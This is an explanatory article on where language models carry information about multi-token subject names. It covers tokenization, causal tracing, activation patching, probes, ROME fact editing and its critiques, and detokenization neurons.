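# Where language models keep information about subjects that span several tokens

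## How a language model processes a name made of several tokens

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model that has learned about American landmarks gives a high probability to "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used this prompt to study how a model gets from a name to a fact about it. Later papers also use the Space Needle as an example.

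The model receives text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in that study, receives "Space Needle" as "Space", "Need" and "le". At each token's position in the input, the model builds up a separate vector, layer by layer. Information about the Space Needle could therefore be at "Space", at "le", at "downtown", or spread across all of them. A vector may also hold one kind of information without the others, such as which fragments made up the name, which tower it refers to, or which city the tower is in.

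The subject of a factual prompt is the person, place or thing the prompt is about. The last subject token is the final token of the subject, here "le". The prediction position is the position of the prompt's final token, here "downtown", because the model predicts the next token from the vector there.

### Tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary before training the model, using byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The merges depend on frequency and not on meaning, so common words end up as single tokens and rarer ones as several.

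Tokenizers can split words and names in ways that look arbitrary. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so neither "north" nor "east" is a token. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens ("Hawai", "i"), but lowercase "hawaii" becomes four ("ha", "w", "ai", "i"). "Patrolling" becomes "pat" and "rolling", two English words unrelated to its meaning. People's names are split in similar ways. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) shows the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

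How finely a name splits depends on the model. Llama-2-7b has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, GPT-2 has about 50,000 and Llama-3-8b has 128,000, and a larger vocabulary leaves more words whole. The last subject token of the same name can therefore be a meaningless syllable in one model and a full word in another. For example, "Needle" in "Space Needle" can split into "Need", which suggests a verb, and "le", which could end many words. The model then has to use the combination of tokens to connect the name to a tower in Seattle.

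### The grid of hidden states

The model first looks up an embedding vector for each token, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then produces an updated vector, called a hidden state, at every position. Meng and colleagues draw these states as a grid, with positions along one side and layers along the other. The example prompt has seven tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so there are 336 hidden states in addition to the seven starting vectors. The model converts only the last-layer state at "downtown" into probabilities for the next token, so the other states affect that prediction only through their effect on this one.

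With i for the position and l for the layer, the update is

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the hidden state, a is the output of the attention part of the layer and m is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights that add up to one over the positions available to it. Each weight depends on how well a "query" vector computed from the receiving state matches a "key" vector computed from the state at each of those positions. The head then adds up "value" vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights and writes the result into the receiving state. A value vector has far fewer dimensions than a hidden state, so one head passes on only part of what it reads.

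The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate vector is usually several times longer than the hidden state, and each of its entries, called neurons, can respond to some pattern in the input. The MLP at "le" can respond to the combination of "Space" and "Needle", but only after attention heads have brought information about the earlier fragments to that position. Geva and colleagues stress that attention is the only module through which positions communicate.

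*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives a similar summary of the usual roles. Attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. Attention heads can also hold facts in their own weights. The order of operations varies between models. In GPT-2, the MLP works on the state after attention has added to it. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so what attention adds to "le" in one layer reaches an MLP only in the next.

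Each layer only adds to the previous state, so a hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and everything that attention and MLPs have added at that position so far. If a fragment's identity becomes hard to read from the hidden state at "le" in the early layers, an effect that Feucht and colleagues call token erasure, then either some component has added a vector that cancels it or other content has made it hard to pick out.

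Some recent models update the hidden state differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel copies of the hidden state at each position and mixes them between layers. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which different parts of a layer read different mixtures, and notes that several recent large models already use a simpler form of the idea. The main experiments on subject tokens used GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama models, which use the plain sum.

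### One-way attention

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the model sets the attention weights on later positions to zero. The hidden state at a position therefore depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally.

In the prompts "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Station is in orbit", the hidden state at "Space" is identical at every layer because the text up to that point is identical, so it cannot contain "Seattle" in only the first prompt. Feucht and colleagues make the same point with "Space Jam" and "Space Station", and add that in practice a model can sometimes identify a name before its last token. After "The", "E" and "iff", for example, the model may already be able to identify the Eiffel Tower, with "el" and "Tower" still to come.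 How early a name becomes recognisable depends on how common it is and on the text before it.

Of the subject's tokens, only the last, "le", can attend to all the others. This makes it a natural place to put the name together, and Geva and colleagues concentrate on it for this reason. But "is", "in" and "downtown" can also attend to the whole name. The architecture would therefore allow a model to leave the fragments separate until the prediction position and combine them there, so only experiments can show where a model combines them.

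Earlier positions also keep their own states. In layer 30, a head at "downtown" can still attend to the layer-29 state at "Space", regardless of how the state at "le" has changed. A fragment of the name that is no longer readable at the last subject token may still be readable one or two positions earlier, and the model can attend to that position when repeating the name word for word.

That holds for ordinary attention, but some newer models use linear attention in many of their layers, which replaces the separate entries for earlier positions with a single running state of fixed size. In these layers, a later token cannot look up a separate entry for "Space". *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one design that combines three linear attention layers with one ordinary attention layer, which keeps some direct access to earlier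 tokens.

### Weights and activations

When people say that a model "stores" a fact, they may mean in its weights or in its activations. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations, which include the hidden states, are the values the model computes while processing a particular prompt. The example prompt does not mention Seattle, so the link between the tower and the city must already be in the weights. The link must also appear in the activations while the model runs, or it could not affect the prediction.

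One influential account treats an MLP as a key-value memory. The first matrix detects a pattern, such as the representation of a particular subject, and the second writes an associated vector into the hidden state. Meng and colleagues tested a version of this idea by altering the second matrix of a single MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. They intervened on weights, whereas most of the evidence about individual tokens comes from interventions on activations, and the two methods may point to different layers.

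*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring where models keep facts, reports results from causal tracing, a method that damages the subject's tokens and checks which single activation brings the answer back when restored. Restoration had its largest effect at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown", although the weights were the same. An earlier paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), found no statistical correlation between the layer causal tracing picks out for a fact and how well an edit to the MLP weights there succeeds. A tracing result is evidence about the path a fact takes through one prompt and should not be read as the fact's location in the weights.

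### Readable, sufficient, necessary

Even if we consider only activations, "the state at 'le' holds the information" can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test: the information can be read from the state, restoring the state is enough to bring back the answer, or removing the state destroys the answer.

To find out whether a property, such as which token came just before, can be read from a model's hidden states, researchers train a small classifier called a probe. They run the model on many texts, collect the hidden states at some layer and train the probe to predict the property from them. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is readable from that layer. The main limitation, according to Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, is that researchers train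 the probe separately from the model, so its success shows that the hidden state and the property are correlated but doesn't show whether the model uses the property. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models of this type, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The state at "le" depends only on the text up to "le", so the result applies there too, and strictly speaking that state still determines every token before it. When a linear probe can no longer read "Space" there, the information is no longer in a form the probe can use, but the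 rest of the model may or may not be able to use it.

Testing the other two claims requires activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If the Colosseum prompt, whose answer is under study, is called "clean" and the Louvre prompt "corrupted", this patch tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer "Rome". Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run instead tests whether the clean activation is sufficient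 to restore "Rome", and neither result implies the other.

A toy model illustrates the differences. It adapts a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, whose version completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Here, "Space" and "Needle" are one token each, and the model predicts "Seattle" directly from the position of "Needle". In layer 1, an attention head copies "Space" to that position. In layer 2, a neuron writes "Seattle" only if the state there contains both words. Nothing else affects the output. The corrupted prompt is "Paper Lantern".

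| Activation at "Needle" | What a probe can read from it | Restoring it brings back "Seattle" | Removing it destroys "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the attention head | "Space" | No | Yes |
| Whole hidden state after layer 1 | "Space" and "Needle", no city | Yes | Yes |
| Output of the neuron | "Seattle" | Yes | Yes |
| Copy of "Space" left over after layer 2 | "Space" | No | No |

Restoring only the head's output fails because the neuron then receives "Space" together with "Lantern". The leftover copy remains after layer 2 because layers only add to what is already there. A probe will find the copy, though it no longer has any effect.

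Restoring the whole hidden state after layer 1 brings back the answer, even though that state does not contain the city. The state identifies the tower, and the neuron in layer 2 supplies the city. A probe for cities would fail on the state, at least for names outside the probe's training set. So when restoring the state at a subject's last token recovers "Seattle", the state may already contain the city, or it may contain just enough about the name for later layers to look the city up.

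If a second neuron does the same job as the first, restoring either one is enough to recover the output, and removing either one alone changes nothing. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70 percent of a removed component's effect. A small drop after removal is therefore weak evidence that the component was unused.

Trained networks also show these mismatches between what probes can read from a state and what patching it changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts shapes on a grid and has the same kinds of layers as a language model. In the middle layers, patching the state at a single shape could change the count from one to two, although probes recovered the count poorly from such states. In the final layers, probes read the count with more than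 90 percent accuracy, but patching the states had no effect. The result shows that the mismatch can occur in both directions, but it comes from one small network with an artificial task, so it is only weak evidence of how common the mismatch is in language models.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that reads truthfulness from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. The paper splits those states into about 16,000 component features and ranks them twice, by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Two features were in the top sixteen of both lists. Removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 percent of statements. Removing sixteen that ranked high only for the probe changed it for 6 percent, compared with 1 percent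 for random features. The features that ranked high only for the probe therefore had some effect, but most of what the probe picked up from them had little to do with the model's answer.

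## What causal tracing shows about where a fact is carried

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which applies the test of sufficiency to the hidden states at every token and layer. Most claims about the special role of the last subject token build on their results.

### Three runs of one prompt

The method runs the model on the same prompt under three conditions. In the first, the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter saves the hidden state at every position and layer. In the second, the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space", "Need" and "le" before the first layer. Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, which is enough to remove most of the information in the name. The rest of the prompt is unchanged,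 so "is in downtown" still indicates that a city comes next, but little remains to indicate which one.

The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one position and layer, the experimenter replaces the hidden state with the clean one and lets every later computation proceed normally. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, restoring that state alone undid some of the damage. The experimenter repeats the third run for each remaining position and layer, for a total of 336 restorations for this prompt in GPT-2 XL.

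Two differences summarise the outcome. Let P be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(i, l) its probability when the experimenter restores the state at position i after layer l. Then

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of state (i, l) = P\*(i, l) − P\*

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one hidden state raises it again. The numbers below are made up as an example.

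| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | |
| Restored at "Space", layer 15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Restored at "le", layer 15 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Restored at "le", last layer | 0.05 | 0 |
| Restored at "downtown", starting vector | 0.05 | 0 |
| Restored at "downtown", last layer | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The total effect is 0.55, and restoring the layer-15 state at "le" recovers 0.35 of it, or about 64 percent. The last three rows follow from the architecture alone. No later layer can use the last-layer state at "le", so restoring it changes nothing. Restoring the starting vector at "downtown" also changes nothing, because the noise affects only the subject and the vector is the same in both runs. The model converts the last-layer state at "downtown" into its prediction, so restoring that state brings back the full probability. Information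 about the subject has to move from the name to the prediction position somewhere between the first and last layers, and the grid of indirect effects shows roughly where.

Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect. The state at "le" after layer 16 is the state after layer 15 plus an update, so restoring either one brings back much of the same information. Large effects over ten consecutive layers may therefore come from one piece of information that stays in place throughout.

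### Results for GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. They had the model continue prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts about named subjects that they built for the same paper, and kept the texts in which the model named the correct answer before any other capitalised word. They repeated each corruption with ten samples of noise. The probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.47 percent in the corrupted run. The paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

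Restoration worked well in two regions of the grid. One was the last layers at the prediction position, where the architecture guarantees it. The other was the middle layers at the last subject token, which the paper presents as a new discovery. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15, which is just under half of the total effect. States at the earlier subject tokens had little effect on average. (The appendix says that restoring layer 15 raises the probability to 15.0 percent, a gain of only about 6.5 points, which does not match the 8.7 in the main text.)

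The best layer differs from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 19.5 percent, a gain of 11 points. Picking the maximum of many noisy measurements inflates that number somewhat. Even so, restoring any single state at this position leaves a good part of the lost probability unrecovered. The rest may depend on clean information at the earlier subject tokens, or the noisy states that remain there may interfere when later positions attend to them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

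Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately to find out which produces the useful state at the last subject token. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention. At the last word of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring its outputs in a window centred on layer 32 raised the answer's probability by about 8 points, to 16.5 percent. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the prediction position.

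Attention at "le" still has to bring in "Space" and "Need", even though its figure is low. When the experimenter restores only the attention outputs, the noisy embedding of "le" is still in the sum, so the MLPs receive a damaged combination, as in the toy model.

#### Cutting out the MLPs

Meng and colleagues tested whether a restored state still depends on later MLPs to retrieve the fact. They first saved the outputs of the MLPs at the restored position during the corrupted run. They then inserted the clean state as before, but held every MLP at that position to its corrupted output, so that the clean state could not change their outputs.

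States in the lowest layers lost their effect under this treatment, while states in higher layers kept nearly all of theirs. The change came at about layer 18. This fits a sequence in which the early state at "le" identifies the subject, the middle MLPs add facts about it, and the state after those MLPs no longer depends on them.

Freezing an MLP in its corrupted condition does more than remove it, because its output still adds wrong information. A state inserted at layer 5 has more than forty such outputs added to it, compared with only a few for a state inserted at layer 40, so we would expect some decline in the lower layers anyway. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs showed no comparable change between low and high layers, which helps address this problem.

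The test freezes MLPs only at the subject position. The MLPs at "downtown" could still supply "Seattle", so the test does not show that the later state already contains it.

#### Corrupting one more token

In the basic experiment, "le" is both the last subject token and the last token with noise. The peak there could therefore mark where the noise ends, since every later token starts from a clean embedding. Meng and colleagues checked this by also adding noise to the next token, "is". If the peak marked the end of the noise, it should have moved to "is", but it stayed at "le". The effects were somewhat smaller, which they attribute to the model losing some information about what the prompt asks.

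### Names whose last token matters little

The appendix to the same paper shows some exceptions to these averages. When GPT-2 XL names Microsoft as the developer of the NTFS file system, the decisive MLP activity is at the last letter of the acronym, as the general account predicts. In a similar sentence about Windows Media Player, it is at "Windows", and some information also appears to pass through attention at "Media". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" matters but "Electric" does not. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame". In one of these last two cases, restoring the state at the final token even made the correct answer less likely.

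In each of these exceptions, an early token already narrows the answer. "Windows" suggests Microsoft, "Mitsubishi" suggests Tokyo and "Madame" suggests France. The model can start retrieving associations at that token, and later tokens of the name may add little. The appendix includes these cases as examples, without a count of how many of the 1,000 facts behave the same way.

A similar trace appears in the Alignment Forum post *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, which replicated the method with independently written code. Adding noise only to the tokens of "Eiffel" in the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" lowered the probability of "Paris" from about 0.93 to about 0.1. Restoration helped most at the last token of "Eiffel", around layers 10 to 20, and at the end of the prompt from about layer 30. The word "tower" was not one of the main sites, although it ends the name.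 Because "tower" received no noise, this trace is not directly comparable with those in the original paper, but it suggests that the important position is often the one where the name becomes recognisable, which in most names is the last token or close to it.

### How much depends on the noise

Embeddings with large random noise never occur during training, so the model may behave abnormally in the corrupted run for reasons unrelated to missing facts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with a milder corruption that replaces the subject with another real one. They collected 145 pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. In one pair, the subjects are the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple, and the answers are their cities, Paris and Kyoto.

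In one experiment, researchers restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL in windows of five layers. When they had corrupted the subject with noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with the original result. When they had replaced the subject with another one, the peak barely stood out. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

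Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from a different task and a smaller model, GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. Adding noise to the second "John" made the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary" instead, the heads worked normally and picked out "John", the correct answer to the new prompt.

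They then restored the clean signals from another group of heads, which normally direct the copying heads' attention. This brought back the full preference for the right name after replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently damaged parts of the computation that restoring these heads did not repair. The paper calls this evidence tentative and does not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, the comparison was reversed, with replacement giving peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise.

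The two kinds of corruption also test for different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple keeps everything the two have in common, such as being a famous building in a city, so restoring a state can reveal only what distinguishes Paris from Kyoto. Noise removes the shared information too, so a restored state can help just by indicating that the subject is a building. This may partly explain why the peak is taller under noise, in which case neither curve is wrong.

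Meng and colleagues tried other noise distributions. Noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings gave similar traces with smaller effects, and noise of only one standard deviation did too little damage for tracing to work. These checks show that the pattern does not depend on one noise distribution, but they all still feed the model artificial embeddings. The Alignment Forum post used noise about five times as strong as the original, because many of its prompts were easy for the model. Restoring some states helped at low noise levels but hurt at higher ones, and the post's author saw no principled way to choose the level.

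#### Probability or logits

How strongly the last subject token stands out also depends on how restoration is measured. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Zhang and Nanda measured restoration by the probability of the correct answer and by the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a particular wrong answer. They summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

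| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above one means that the last token had a larger total effect than the middle tokens. Measured by probability, its effect was clearly larger under both kinds of corruption. Measured by logit difference, its effect was only slightly larger when the subject was replaced, and it was smaller when noise was added.

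A moderate rise in an answer's logit adds almost nothing to its probability when that probability is near zero, but adds a lot when the answer is already fairly likely. Measuring by probability therefore makes strong effects look stronger and nearly hides weak ones. The logit figures suggest that the earlier tokens of a name contribute more than the original averages imply. The measurements cover only MLP outputs, so they do not show how the ratio would change for whole hidden states.

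#### Restoring several layers at once

The 6.6-point peak for MLPs came from restoring ten layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. The joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. When layers were restored one at a time, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak.

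They suggest two reasons. Restoring several layers at once may stop corrupted information from flowing through the window, or the layers may jointly carry out a step that none can do alone. Either way, the MLP result describes several layers working together, so the centre of the peak does not identify a single layer that holds the fact. Meng and colleagues had themselves proposed that information builds up over many middle layers.

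The objection to noise applies to the 8.7-point result, but the objection to windows does not, because a whole hidden state already contains everything added at that position up to its layer.

### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A model can answer correctly without recalling a fact, for example by answering "Sweden" because a name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) built separate sets of prompts for different ways of arriving at an answer and ran causal tracing on each set separately.

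The exact-recall set contains correct answers about subjects that are fairly well known, judged by Wikipedia page views. The answer had to be among the model's top three predictions for at least five different wordings of the question, and filters removed cases with an obvious shortcut. One example is "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Singapore". The heuristics set uses invented names, so there was no fact to recall. GPT-2 XL gives the made-up Hirashima Hideyoshi Japanese citizenship, presumably because of the name. The guesswork set contains obscure subjects for which an answer appeared under only one wording. One such answer was that the Berlin record label Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia. A fourth set consists of ordinary Wikipedia sentences that don't require recalling a fact.

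They traced 1,000 prompts from each set and expressed each effect as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced the clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. With heuristics, no position was decisive, although the last subject token mattered more than in ordinary sentences. With guesses and ordinary sentences, the largest effects came from late layers at the end of the prompt. Results from two Llama 2 models support the same conclusions.

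These results strengthen the original account for facts that a model has memorised, but limit how far it applies to other predictions. They also show that an average can mislead. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesses in roughly equal parts, the average showed the familiar peak, even though two thirds of the prompts did not show it on their own. Exact recall tends to come with more confident predictions, which may be why it dominates the average.

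This matters for the earlier experiments because CounterFact mixes prompts that may test exact recall with prompts that models may answer using heuristics. Of 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, Saynova and colleagues found 510 that may rest on heuristics and about 478 that may be exact recall. Some prompts give away the answer whatever the subject is. For example, "professionally plays the sport of ice" can be completed with "hockey" without a name. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the recorded answer more likely. The answer about Madame de Montesson could also rest on a heuristic, since a French title is a good clue to where someone died.

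The separation between the sets is imperfect. According to the paper, the filters miss some shortcuts, and the traces show larger effects at the end of the prompt when the model's answer has a low probability. Part of the contrast between recall and guesswork may therefore reflect differences in confidence. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL also covers only 191 different facts, in 1,322 wordings. Still, a small neural network given only the tracing results for GPT-2 XL identified which of the four sets a prompt came from 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. That would be hard to achieve if the traces were mostly noise.

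When a model has memorised a phrase word for word, the useful information seems to reach the end of the prompt in earlier layers than it does for facts. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* compared about 40 prompts, including factual questions and stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia". The information moved from the noised token to the end of the prompt at around layers 25 to 35 for facts, layers 15 to 22 for English stock phrases, and layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk". The sample is small, and the stock phrases were easier for the model, which could explain part of the difference.

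### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues used a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to make a language model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME treats an MLP as a key-value memory, and in GPT-2 XL they applied it to the MLP at layer 18. The key is the vector of neuron activations inside that MLP at the last subject token. For the Space Needle, ROME runs the model on several short random texts that end with the name and averages the activations at "le", the name's last token. It then makes a small change to the MLP's second matrix so that this key returns a new value that leads the model to answer "Paris".

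The key contains no separate entry for "Space" or "Need", so an edit can single out the Space Needle only if the information distinguishing it from other things whose names end in "le" has reached the "le" position by layer 18. The success of the edits is some evidence that it has. After editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it still preferred the true answer in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit, so the keys overlapped only slightly. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that, on another dataset, editing methods that rely on causal tracing generally did poorly at leaving similar but unrelated facts unchanged.

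Meng and colleagues also tried edits with keys from other token positions and layers. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. Keys from earlier or later tokens gave edits that carried over poorly to new wordings or affected other subjects. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

#### Does tracing predict where to edit?

That conclusion rests on averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* looked at individual facts to test whether an edit at a given layer works better for facts that tracing places at that layer. The experiment measured the tracing effect at a series of layers for each of 652 facts that GPT-J could recall, then used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer. Each edit's score was the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

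At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Edits at layer 6 changed many facts whose strongest tracing effects were well away from that layer, for instance in layers 16 to 20.

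ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This does not seem to fully explain the result, because the result held for scores based on reworded prompts and on similar subjects. It also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other editing methods.

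Later versions of the experiment made the editing task more like causal tracing. In some, the edit had to erase or strengthen a known fact instead of inserting a false one. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, which is what restoration does in causal tracing. Tracing did help predict which edits worked in that version, but it explained only about 3 percent more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

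The paper's suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If this is right, a successful edit at a layer shows that an answer can be inserted there, but not that the original answer came from there.

These results are a reason not to read a tracing peak as a fact's location in the weights, but they are much weaker evidence about token positions. For each layer, the main analysis used the largest tracing effect at any position, so it compared layers, not token positions such as "Space" and "le". According to the paper, causal tracing revealed the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. The paper adds that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence on this point too.

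#### Later replies

More recent work has weakened the case for using edits to confirm a location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Probes had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness. A simple intervention on those heads made answers more truthful, while the same intervention on random heads usually had little effect, which looked like good evidence for the location.

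They then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training that could change the attention outputs throughout the model, but so did random sets of 16. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five did as well on their own, and none of the five had scored high on the probes. The selected heads' earlier advantage had come from the way the simple intervention worked.

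Wang and Veitch show that a clear difference between locations under one editing method can disappear under a better one. They studied truthfulness and attention heads, so their result doesn't directly refute anything about facts and subject tokens, but it does suggest a weakness in ROME's comparison of positions. ROME assumes that an MLP looks up facts with a key for the subject, and it may favour the last subject token because that is where this assumption fits best. Nobody can tell from the ROME results alone whether the difference between positions would also disappear under a better method.

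Tracing and editing can agree when both are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In both, causal tracing agreed with two other ways of locating factual recall, one based on gradients and one on disabling MLPs. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effects had already declined. LLaDA's high average correlation is compatible with the near-zero correlations for individual facts in GPT-J, since tracing can indicate a good general range of layers without predicting the best layer for any one fact.

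*KnowledgeDebugger* reports a shift in the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower similar to the one between two wordings about the Space Needle. Tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts are too few to show how large such shifts usually are, but this eight-layer spread is wider than the five-layer windows used in many tracing experiments.

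## How the tokens of a name are combined at its last position

Causal tracing usually locates a useful state at the last subject token. For such a state to form for "Space Needle", information about "Space" and "Need" must reach the position of "le", and some component there must detect the combination. Researchers call this process detokenization.

### Neurons that respond to words and phrases

The term "detokenization" dates from 2022. It first described how the initial layers turn multi-token and compound words into a meaningful representation, according to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025). One example was a set of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

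In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to specific compound words. They chose 21 compounds whose two words mean something different together, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each one, they trained probes limited to a few neurons, sometimes just one. A neuron for "social security" had to respond to that pair but not to "social" with a different second word or "security" with a different first word.

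Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those examples would have thought it was a neuron about German.

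Groups of neurons did much better than single neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons in the same layer, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose one neuron fires on "social security", "prime factors" and "red herring", a second on "social security" and "hot dog", and a third on "social security" and "Latin America". None of them identifies a phrase alone, but all three fire together only on "social security".

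This arrangement lets a model recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron. Sharing neurons causes little confusion because only one pair of tokens can end at each position. Gurnee and colleagues expected layers that encode phrases this way to have neurons with unusually large input weights and strongly negative biases, and they found such neurons in early layers. They did not switch these neurons off to test whether the model relies on them.

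### How attention finds the other tokens

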